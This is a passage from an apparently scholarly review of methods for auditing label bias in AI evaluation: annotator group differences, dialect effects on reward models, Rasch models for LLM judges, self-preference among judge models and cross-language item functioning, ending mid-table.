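A direct test has to compare how groups answer several questions about the same material. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, developed a questionnaire for this, with items such as "This post encourages violence" and "This post shows intolerance". They gave it to 170 people and used factor analysis across groups to study how age and personality related to the ratings. The sample is small for such an analysis, and because respondents saw only one hateful post and one neutral one, it would be hard to separate how a group reads the questions from how it reacts to that particular post.

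Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) had far more data for *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. About 10,000 people had rated 50,000 social media comments on ten questions covering respect, insult, violence and other aspects of hate speech. The researchers modelled the log odds of a rater's choosing category k over the category below it as

ln(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k,

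where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to category k. Severity here has an unusual meaning, since a higher α makes high ratings less likely.

To test for differential rater functioning, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model separately to comments aimed at Black people and comments aimed at white people, then compared each rater's α in the two sets. After adjusting for how hateful the comments were, the median Black rater's odds of giving a higher hate rating were 1.42 times as great when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Raters within each group varied widely, and in a related analysis most individual raters showed no significant lean.

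The model can show that the two groups of raters differ, but not which group is right, because no comment's hatefulness is known independently and θ has to be inferred from the ratings. Black raters may recognise hostility that white raters miss, or they may see hostility where there is none. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore call the pattern "sensitivity" rather than "bias".

Both of these studies concern hate speech. Preference datasets usually record a single click per pair, which is too little data for the invariance steps described earlier. If asking raters separately about accuracy, clarity and kindness costs too much, developers can at least record the reason for each click. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had raters choose a reason from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other". Agreement between raters varied with the reason, but the variation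 was not quite significant (p = 0.055). If two groups gave different reasons on the same pairs, that would suggest they were applying different constructs.

### When raters cannot check the answer

Raters can often tell whether an answer is polite, but not whether it will work. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared what people preferred with what helped them. They gave 126 people 300 mathematics and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by a language model. Participants chose the plan they thought would help more, then answered the question using a randomly assigned plan. An item response model combined their accuracy and speed into a score for each plan, adjusting for differences in skill.

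The majority preferred the more helpful plan on only 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions. If the more helpful plan is the gold label, Youden's J is about 0.04 for mathematics and 0.11 for trivia, so the preferences were close to useless as a measure of benefit.

This probably understates how informative the preferences were. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the experiment will sometimes have identified the wrong plan as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have disagreed with it in those cases. With about 150 questions of each kind, each percentage also has a margin of error of about 8 points. But Balepur and colleagues also found that people were about as accurate and fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, and this result doesn't depend on identifying the better plan. Because the assignment was random, it also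 counts against the idea that each person knew which plan would suit them and the majority vote concealed it.

Some of the errors reflected a preference for plans with fewer steps. In mathematics, the number of steps had no detectable effect on how well a plan worked, but in trivia shorter plans did help, so the preference was partly justified there. Other errors were hard to foresee. For example, an instruction to look up a director's "biggest box office hit" sounded sensible but led five participants to an irrelevant page.

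On trivia questions, the study's six reward models gave the higher score to the plan people preferred 63% of the time on average, but to the plan that helped only 52% of the time. On mathematics the figures were 58% and 56%, too small a difference to mean much. At least for trivia, a developer would get a more favourable picture of these reward models by checking their scores against people's preferences than against which plan helped.

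In emotional support, even users may not notice the behaviour that matters. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a language model replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by distressed people as a friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. As a friend, the model was more likely to endorse the poster's account of who was to blame, while as a therapist it more often offered another way of seeing the situation. Ordinary raters found the roles about equally helpful and desirable.

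When asked directly whether a reply endorsed the poster's view, the majority of ordinary raters detected only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, with a specificity of 86%. Suppose 40% of the friend's replies and 20% of the therapist's replies contain endorsement. Raters with these error rates would report it in about 32% and 23%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 9. This would happen even if the raters were equally accurate for both roles, so it isn't label bias between the two groups of replies. But a real difference between groups of content can still almost disappear from the labels.

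Chi and colleagues measured endorsement but not what happened to the people who received it. They suggest endorsement could make a conflict worse, but some posters may be right about who is to blame. The clinically trained raters provide a gold label for the behaviour but not for whether it benefits users.

Raters can also rely on visible signs of scholarship instead of checking an answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, regardless of whether the references were credible or relevant. The researchers in Hou and colleagues' data, who had access to the cited sources, slightly favoured answers with fewer citations. The tasks differed too much for a firm comparison, but the contrast is consistent with raters relying on these signs when they can't or don't check the content. If so, c_g will tend to be larger for raters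 who lack expertise, and for topics or languages in which few raters have any.

### Groups of content: the same text in two dialects

When the groups are types of content, an auditor can often create the matched cases that hospital records lack. The usual method is to rewrite an answer in another dialect while keeping its meaning, so that q stays the same and only z changes.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025) tested 17 reward models in this way on African American Language (AAL), also called African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has one answer marked as better and one as worse. They then used software to translate the prompts and answers from mainstream English into AAL, with rules for grammar and for spelling that reflects pronunciation.

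Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score, was lower in AAL for every reward model. It fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the text was in AAL.

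Both answers in a pair were in the same dialect, so a fixed penalty on AAL can't explain the fall in accuracy. If a reward model took two points off every AAL answer, the same answer in each pair would still win. In the preference model, z_A − z_B is zero for these pairs, so the fall in accuracy means that a_g is lower in AAL and the scores follow quality less closely.

Mire and colleagues tested for bias against AAL itself by comparing the scores of the two versions of each text. All 17 reward models scored the answers machine-translated into AAL lower than the mainstream originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The results were mixed for the 2,365 pairs written by people. Six reward models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream version, nine gave higher scores to the AAL version, and two showed no significant difference.

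The direction of translation may partly explain the conflict. Software produced the AAL versions in the first set, and AAL speakers who had reviewed one part of the software rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In most of the human-written pairs, the AAL text was the original tweet and the mainstream version was the translation. If reward models score original text higher than rewritten text, that would explain some of both results. The human-written texts also had no prompts and came mostly from social media, unlike the text reward models normally score. The evidence for a general penalty on AAL is therefore weaker than the first set of results suggests.

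Mire and colleagues also kept the prompt in AAL and compared replies in the two dialects. Every reward model scored the mainstream replies higher. A chatbot trained on these scores would tend to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Whether this is a bias depends on what the scores are meant to measure. The researchers cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. If the scores are meant to measure these users' considered preferences, favoring the mainstream replies may be correct, though users surely differ.

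The fall in accuracy also depends on the assumption that an answer marked as better in mainstream English is better in AAL. This is reasonable for factual questions, since the software was meant to preserve meaning, but less certain for replies whose quality depends on their tone.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found a less uniform pattern with ten other reward models. The test used reasoning problems written in both AAL and standard English, with the same correct answer following both versions of a problem. The table shows the average reward for the standard version minus the average for the AAL version.

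| Type of problem | Difference in reward | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Standard English |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | Neither (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 | AAL |
| Planning | −0.14 | AAL |

The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, but their direction changed with the topic for every reward model. The simple average of the four differences is only about 0.06, so an auditor who pooled the problems might have concluded that dialect hardly mattered. The auditor should let the dialect coefficient c_g vary by topic here.

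When Elle had the reward models score single words and word fragments, those found only in dialect texts got higher scores than those found only in standard texts. The scores for whole texts therefore didn't reflect a penalty on particular words either, and a list of words that raise or lower the reward would have been misleading about how whole texts score.

### Comparing rewards across different prompts

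Different groups of people ask different questions, which may matter in practice, but matched pairs leave this out. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tried to test reward models without requiring the same prompts for every group. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and treated the fields as occupational groups. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the real abstract. Song and colleagues assumed that the abstracts were equally good in all fields, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average score.

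None of the eight reward models did. For each model, the differences between fields were highly significant overall, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. But with 2,000 abstracts per field, even small differences can be significant, so significance is a poor measure of their size.

The more basic difficulty is that training doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y₀ and a rejected answer y₁, the training loss is

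−ln σ(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)).

Adding any amount b(x) to the rewards of both answers leaves the loss unchanged. The clicks therefore contain no information about whether an answer about physics should score higher than an answer about economics. A reward model could fit perfectly fair clicks in both fields and still give one field a higher average reward.

The offset usually does no harm when developers train a chatbot on the rewards, because the chatbot chooses between answers to the same prompt. The standard training objective balances the reward against a penalty for straying from the original model π₀, and its optimum is

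π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, exp(b(x) / β), so their probabilities don't change.

Song and colleagues report that the two top-ranked reward models were also the fairest, but their measure of fairness depends on the arbitrary zero point of each model's reward scale. It divides the largest difference between fields by the overall average reward. If two fields average 1 and 2, the result is 67%. Adding 10 to every reward lowers it to 9% without changing how the model ranks the answers. One reward model scored −112% because its average reward was negative.

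Most of the reward models ranked the fields similarly, so the averages aren't due to chance alone. The models may share training data, or titles in some fields may better indicate what the abstract should contain. Neither explanation implies that the labels were unfair to economists.

Average rewards matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps only training examples with a reward above 5, and equally good answers average 6 in physics and 4 in economics. The developer will throw away most of the economics examples. To show that this is unfair, the auditor needs evidence from outside the reward model that the answers are equally good.

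When groups ask different questions, a better test compares answers to the same prompt. For example, an auditor could introduce a factual error into each abstract and check how often the original gets the higher score in each field. The prompts could then differ between fields, as long as the errors were equally serious and equally easy to spot.

The same offset complicates Elle's results. The answer was identical and only the dialect of the problem changed, so the differences in the table may be mostly offsets that training left undetermined. Mire and colleagues compared two replies to the same AAL prompt, which avoids this difficulty and gives better evidence of how a chatbot would learn to behave.

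### Tracing a fault to the labels

A biased reward model doesn't prove that the clicks were biased. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and it may see few examples from a small group. Either could produce unequal scores even if every click were right.

An auditor who has the clicks can test both the clicks and the reward model on the same pairs of answers, such as pairs that are equally good and differ only in dialect. The reward model's implied rate of choosing one answer over the other is the logistic function σ of the difference in their rewards.

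| Raters choose the mainstream version | Reward model's implied rate | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | The starting model, or too few examples |
| 69% | 69% | The labels |
| 69% | 50% | The labels, but the reward model has not learned the bias |

The second row is only suggestive. If the training data contained hardly any pairs that differed in dialect, the reward model can't have learned much from them, and it may have got the same tendency from its starting model. A developer can test whether the clicks caused the tendency by correcting them on those pairs, retraining from the same starting model and checking whether the rate falls towards 50%. Repeating the training with the original clicks and a different starting model tests whether the tendency came from the starting model.

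Neither dialect study did this. Mire and colleagues tested finished reward models and had no clicks from people reading the AAL versions, so their results are about the reward models, not the labels. They found little AAL in the preference datasets used for training and suggest that this partly explains the fall in accuracy. That would be a shortage of examples rather than label bias, and more data from AAL speakers could help.

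Elle's results also suggest that the labels aren't the only cause. Two reward models from the research institute AI2 leaned in opposite directions. The difference was +0.41 for the one built on a base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 for the one built on a version already trained to follow instructions. Elle trained no models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting model. Still, a developer who found such a reversal would have little reason to begin by replacing the raters.

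## Auditing LLM judges and raters

An auditor can inspect the clicks used to train a reward model, but an LLM judge usually has no click data, so the auditor has to test its verdicts. A judge that is stricter than people may distort a comparison very little if it is equally strict with every text. Label bias arises when its strictness depends on whom a text is about or which AI model wrote it.

### The many-facet Rasch model

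Testing researchers developed the many-facet Rasch model for human examiners, some of whom mark harder than others. It adds the rater to the Rasch model of item responses. For case n, item i and rater j, the log odds of choosing category k over the category below it are

ln(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

As in the previous section, θ_n is the case's level of the construct, δ_i is the item's difficulty, α_j is the rater's severity and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to category k. A severe rater gives low ratings, and so is less likely to flag hateful comments. The thresholds should rise with k, because "strongly agree" should require a higher level of the construct than "agree".

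Suppose a comment has θ = 1, a question has δ = 0.5, and the threshold between "neither" and "agree" is 0.2. For a rater with α = 0, the log odds are 0.3, so the odds of "agree" over "neither" are 1.35 to 1. For a rater with α = −0.5, they are 2.2 to 1. The second rater's odds are 1.65 times the first's, and under the model this ratio is the same for every comment and question.

The model can include other facets. *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching* used four facets to model ratings of apprentice teachers: the apprentice, the item, the supervisor and the occasion. Such a model can adjust an apprentice's score to account for a strict supervisor.

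To test for differential rater functioning, the analyst subtracts one more term, β_jm, where m is the case's group. If β_jm is zero, rater j is as severe toward group m as in general. If it is −0.4, the rater's odds of giving group m the higher of two adjacent ratings are exp(0.4) ≈ 1.5 times what the rater's general severity implies. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a test of whether β_jm differs from zero.

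*Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* ran this kind of test on 390 pairings of raters with candidates for managerial jobs. It flagged a rater who placed one candidate at 0.52 on the ability scale when the model predicted 1.80, a gap of about 2.1 standard errors. But chance alone would produce gaps of at least two standard errors in about 18 of the 390 pairings, so this flag is weak evidence against the rater.

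The test also can't detect a bias that all the raters share, for the same reason that DIF tests miss a bias that all the items share. To detect one, the analyst has to fix θ using information from outside the panel.

### Nine language models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used human ratings for this purpose. They had nine LLMs rate comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the dataset used to compare Black and white raters in the previous section. They fixed each comment's θ and each question's δ at the values estimated from the corpus's 11,143 human raters, then used the LLMs' ratings to estimate only the severities, the thresholds and any interaction terms.

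All nine LLMs flagged comments more readily than the median human. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of giving the higher of two adjacent ratings were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (r = 0.52).

The LLMs' lean varied across questions, so a developer can't fully correct for it by subtracting α_j, which only removes a uniform lean. Of the 90 interactions between LLMs and questions, 30 were significant. On the direct question of whether a comment is hate speech, every LLM flagged more readily than its general severity implied. Most flagged less readily on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, about 88% of both people and LLMs rated one comment about disabled people as calling for violence, but 75% of people and only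 11% of the LLMs rated it as calling for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the severe questions more literally than people do. A developer who replaced human raters with LLMs could therefore get too many flags or too few, depending on which question supplied the label.

The researchers then tested for differences by target, using 5,990 comments and 14 identity groups. Of the 126 interactions, 82 were significant. The table gives the direction for four of the groups, relative to each LLM's general severity.

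| Target of the comment | How readily the LLMs flagged it |
|---|---|
| Muslims | More readily, for all nine |
| Jewish people | More readily, for most |
| Gay people | Less readily, for most |
| Black people | Less readily for the more capable LLMs in general, more readily for the less capable ones |

The paper's loosest threshold for significance is p < 0.1. If both counts use it, chance alone would produce about 9 of the 30 significant interactions and 13 of the 82. Joint tests of all the interactions show that many are real, but with thousands of comments, the size of each odds ratio is more informative than its significance.

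An LLM's severity can also change with how the questions are presented. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, putting genocide first, most of the LLMs became less likely to flag, and the change was significant for the four least capable. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the higher rating fell by nearly half. When they asked the questions one at a time, MiniMax M2.5's severity changed from −0.40 to −1.03.

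A judge's severity can also change with the material. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 LLM judges on two collections of student essays, and their severity relative to human markers shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations between collections. The paper reports these sizes as exploratory because the collections differ in several ways at once. Even so, a developer should estimate a judge's severity on the material and rubric it will be used for.

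### What anchoring to human raters assumes

Anchoring treats the human scores as the truth. Suppose human raters underestimate the hatefulness of comments about one group by 0.3 on the θ scale. An LLM that judged those comments perfectly would have an estimated β of −0.3 and appear to flag them too readily. In general, the estimate is the LLM's bias minus the human raters' bias, and an auditor can't separate the two using the ratings.

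The human part is the same for every LLM. All nine LLMs leaned the same way on comments about Muslims, which could reflect a bias they share, perhaps from similar safety training, or human raters overlooking hostility towards Muslims. On comments about Black people, the LLMs leaned in opposite directions, which no error in the human scale could produce by itself. At least some of the LLMs must rate those comments more harshly or more leniently than they rate comments in general, although the data don't show which ones.

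The human scale also depends on who rated the comments. In the earlier study of this corpus, Black raters tended to give higher hate ratings when the target was Black. A scale based only on Black raters would probably place comments about Black people higher, and the more capable LLMs would then look even more lenient toward those comments.

Anchoring also assumes that the questions relate to each other in the same way for LLMs as for people. The 30 item interactions are evidence against this. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the LLMs' ratings alone, the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further from the rest than on the human scale. The two scales still ranked the comments in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92). An LLM may therefore be good enough to find the most hateful comments but still be wrong about how many exceed a fixed cut-off.

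The model also treats the human scores as exact, although some comments in the larger set had only four human raters. The p-values are therefore probably somewhat too small.

### When the groups are the AI models being graded

In most benchmarks with an LLM judge, the cases are answers and the group is the AI model that wrote them. The construct is often yes-or-no, such as whether an answer is correct. The judge's sensitivity is then the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Either can differ between graded models.

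Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes comparing Youden's J between the graded models:

ΔJ = J_A − J_B, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Gold labels cost money, so a team that has labelled one model's answers by hand may want to reuse the judge's error rates on those answers to correct the next model's scores. This shared correction divides the raw gap between the models by J, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction is right only if the judge has the same error rates for both models, which is the reason to compare them. If the rates differ, dividing by J also enlarges the part of the gap that comes from the judge treating the two models differently.

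Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplies the gold labels. The judge graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the gold labels from a third of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest. The shared correction applied Qwen's error rates to both models.

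The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive differences mean that Gemma 3 is more accurate.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| J for Gemma 3 | 0.094 | 0.397 |
| J for Qwen 2.5 | 0.382 | 0.516 |
| ΔJ | −0.289 [−0.456, −0.125] | −0.119 [−0.253, 0.016] |
| True difference in accuracy | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 [−0.173, −0.079] | −0.046 [−0.078, −0.016] |
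| Shared correction | −0.330 [−0.493, −0.194] | −0.089 [−0.156, −0.030] |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 [−0.635, 0.528] | −0.037 [−0.176, 0.081] |
| Tuned difference estimator, separate labels | +0.142 [0.090, 0.195] | −0.007 [−0.050, 0.034] |

In biology, Gemma 3 was nearly 5 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it almost 13 points behind. The shared correction divided that gap by Qwen's J of 0.382, which widened it to 33 points. The corrected interval excluded any lead for Gemma 3, so a reader could not tell from it that the correction had made the error worse.

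Most of the trouble came from sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was low for both models (39.5% and 34.8%). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the answers. Gemma 3 may have chosen the right option after flawed or incomplete reasoning more often than Qwen did. Fiedler's prompt required the judge to accept only accurate and sufficient reasoning, so a judge that followed it would reject such answers, and those rejections would be scored as errors against the answer key. Checking this explanation would require reading the rejected answers. If it holds, the judge and the answer key measure different constructs, and correcting the judge's results towards the answer key is right only if the final answer is what matters.

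### When the difference in J looks acceptable

In mathematics, the interval for ΔJ includes zero, and J is moderate for both models. An auditor who checked only these figures might have approved the shared correction. But the correction gave Qwen a clear lead of about 9 points when the two models were practically tied.

Fiedler derives the error that comes from correcting model A with model B's error rates. Writing π_A for A's true accuracy, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the error in A's corrected accuracy is

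[π_A(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π_A)(Sp_A − Sp_B)] ÷ J_B.

In mathematics, the judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 6 points lower for Gemma 3, and Gemma 3's true accuracy was 0.738. The formula gives an error of about −0.054, which is most of the actual error in Gemma 3's corrected score. A 6-point difference in sensitivity is easy to miss, but it is enough to produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

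The formula also shows why ΔJ can be zero even when the shared correction is badly wrong. Suppose two models are both 70% accurate. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 for model A, and a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 for model B. J is 0.5 for both, so ΔJ is zero. But the judge accepts 45% of A's answers and 75% of B's, and the shared correction doubles this 30-point gap to 60 points.

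Something similar happened in Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3, by 16 points, but its sensitivity was about 5 points higher, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 21 points when its true lead was about 1 point. It is therefore better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as checking ΔJ. In mathematics, this would have exposed the problem with Mistral Large, whose difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. It would have missed the problem with Gemma 4 31B, where neither difference was significant but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 6 points. With about 430 labelled questions, the intervals were too wide to rule out differences large enough to matter.

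Raw verdicts can also give the right gap between two models by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The judge overrated both models by about the same amount, so the raw gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6. An auditor can't tell this case from the biology one using the verdicts alone.

Correcting each model with its own gold labels removes the shared assumption, but it had mixed results. With separate error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimator's interval in biology ran from −0.635 to +0.528, too wide to rank the models. The tuned difference estimator worked well in mathematics. In biology it got the direction right but put Gemma 3's lead at 14 points, and three of its four intervals, across two judges and two labelling budgets, missed the true value. All four used the same random split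 of the questions, so one unlucky set of gold labels may explain the misses. The tuned difference estimator was still the most dependable method Fiedler tried, and it is a reasonable default when each model has its own labels. When J is as low as 0.094, though, the judge adds almost nothing, and the team is in effect relying on its gold labels alone.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also treat models from its own developer differently. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The judges were different sizes from the models that wrote the answers, so no judge graded its own answers.

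Awuni and colleagues hold the graded model family fixed and compare how much support different judges give it. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others would be misleading, because even an unbiased judge from the strongest family should support that family more. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family wins, with ties counted as half.

| Graded family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference between judges, in points | Judge's own family minus the other families it graded, in points |
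|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same extra support. The obvious measure, in the last column, makes the Qwen judge look very biased because Qwen's answers were the strongest, and the Yi judge look perfectly fair because Yi's were the weakest. Separating bias from answer quality follows the same logic as the Rasch model, where the analyst removes the quality of the cases and then looks for an interaction between rater and group.

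This measure still uses the other judges as its standard. A Qwen judge's preference for Qwen's answers might reflect real merits that the other judges miss. To check, Awuni and colleagues had researchers who didn't know which models had written the answers label 400 pairs. Adjusting for these human labels didn't reduce the preference. The check is fairly weak because it relies on two people who agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

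The judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. On average, they assigned each token of that text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since the same features could make a text both predictable and good.

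The order of the answers had a larger effect. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random indecision can't explain rates above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, whatever the order, changes its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, so their estimates may understate the family preference.

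Those models date from 2024, but newer ones behave similarly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The main test hid the models' names, so hiding them does not prevent this. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect.

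The number of places by which judges raised their own answers ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the reported win rates, outside judges ranked Sol's answers about 4.7th on average, while Sol ranked them about 1.7th. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the judges, because some had less room to raise their own answers. Outside judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about 2nd, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97.

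On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge that marks everyone harshly but favors its own answers would be expected to produce this pattern. The score gap mixes general severity with self-preference, whereas ranking all eight answers removes the effect of severity. Doctors have not yet finished checking the answers, so the study shows disagreement with other LLMs rather than with clinical experts.

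Ansari and colleagues found that LLM judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show that judges also favor the other model in their family.

Not all judges favor their own model family. In a similar comparison, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family preference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. On one of its two measures, the Gemini judge scored GPT's work 0.10 higher than the GPT judge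 did, but Gemini's work only 0.07 higher. On the other measure, each judge slightly favored its own family. An auditor therefore has to measure family preference using the particular judges, models and task being audited.

### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Judges from different companies can agree on a wrong verdict, which weakens the common precaution of using several judges and trusting the verdicts they share. Both of Fiedler's judges put Gemma 3 well behind Qwen in biology, by 12.7 and 11.5 points, when Gemma 3 was actually ahead. A team that used the second judge to check the first would have become more confident in a false result. Family preference doesn't explain the error, since one of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, underrated a model from its own family.

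In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far agreement among LLM judges can mislead. Nine LLMs from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge.

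The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different model families. Some of these errors may reflect a shared difference in interpretation, because the LLMs called sentences contradictory far too often and people also disagreed on many of the pairs. But in a separate test, where judges chose between two answers and the better one was known, the panel amounted to about 2.0 effective independent judges.

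Correlated errors become label bias when the feature that misleads the judges is more common in one group's answers. If every judge overrates long answers and model A writes longer ones, the judges will agree that A is better, and they will agree most where the difference in length is greatest.

Agreement can also hide faults in the rating scale. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the LLMs agreed with each other about violence slightly more than people did (0.76 versus 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the LLMs' thresholds on that question were out of order, so the scale's five answers didn't represent five increasing levels.

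Repeating the judgment under changed conditions can expose some of these cases. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) combine a panel's uncertainty with its sensitivity to swapped answers and reworded rubrics in a risk score that needs no gold labels. In one example, the score flagged a unanimous but wrong verdict because the judges were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. On Chatbot Arena votes, the panel disagreed with the human choice 34% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. However, a bias that persists under every rewording will still get a low risk score, and Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a guarantee.

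### What an evaluation report should disclose

Fiedler and Awuni and colleagues both give checklists for reporting. Combined with the other evidence above, they suggest that a report comparing AI models with an LLM judge should include:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and rubric, and whether any of them changed between the results being compared (*LLM Judges as Raters* advises against mixing versions without putting their scores back on a common scale)
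- the raw result beside any corrected one, with the name of the correction
- how many gold labels there were, who or what supplied them, and which graded models' answers they covered
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each graded model, and the differences between models, all with intervals
- what the intervals for the main result cover, such as the choice of test questions, the choice of gold labels or repeated runs of the judge (if the models answered the same questions, the calculation should keep their answers paired)
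- results for each judge separately, including how each judge treated its own family compared with how the other judges treated that family
- how often swapping the order of two answers changed the winner
- whether the ranking survives removing any one judge or family from the panel

When J is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most attractive answer. For the biology test, this would mean reporting both values of J, 0.09 and 0.38, and not ranking the models on the judge's verdicts.

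## Testing benchmark items across languages and kinds of test-taker

Many benchmarks score a model without a judge, by the share of its answers that match a key. This score is still a proxy label. The construct, Y\*, is an ability such as mathematical reasoning, while Y is success on particular questions, in a particular language and format, marked against a key that may contain mistakes.

DIF tests are easy to apply to benchmarks, with AI models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items. The groups compared may be different kinds of model, people and models, or languages. Languages are an unusual case because the same models take the test in every language. But a model may be less able in Swahili than in English, so an analyst can't match each model with itself and attribute any remaining gap to the questions.

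### Translated items

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 102 models answered them. Global MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to business, and 103 models answered 400 of them in each of seven languages. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

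The researchers fitted a Rasch model in each language and ranked the items by difficulty. They used the quarter of items whose ranks varied least across languages as anchors to set the general shift in difficulty between English and each other language. They counted any further change in an item's difficulty as differential item functioning (DIF). They also corrected for multiple testing, aiming to keep false flags to about 5% of all flags.

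| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
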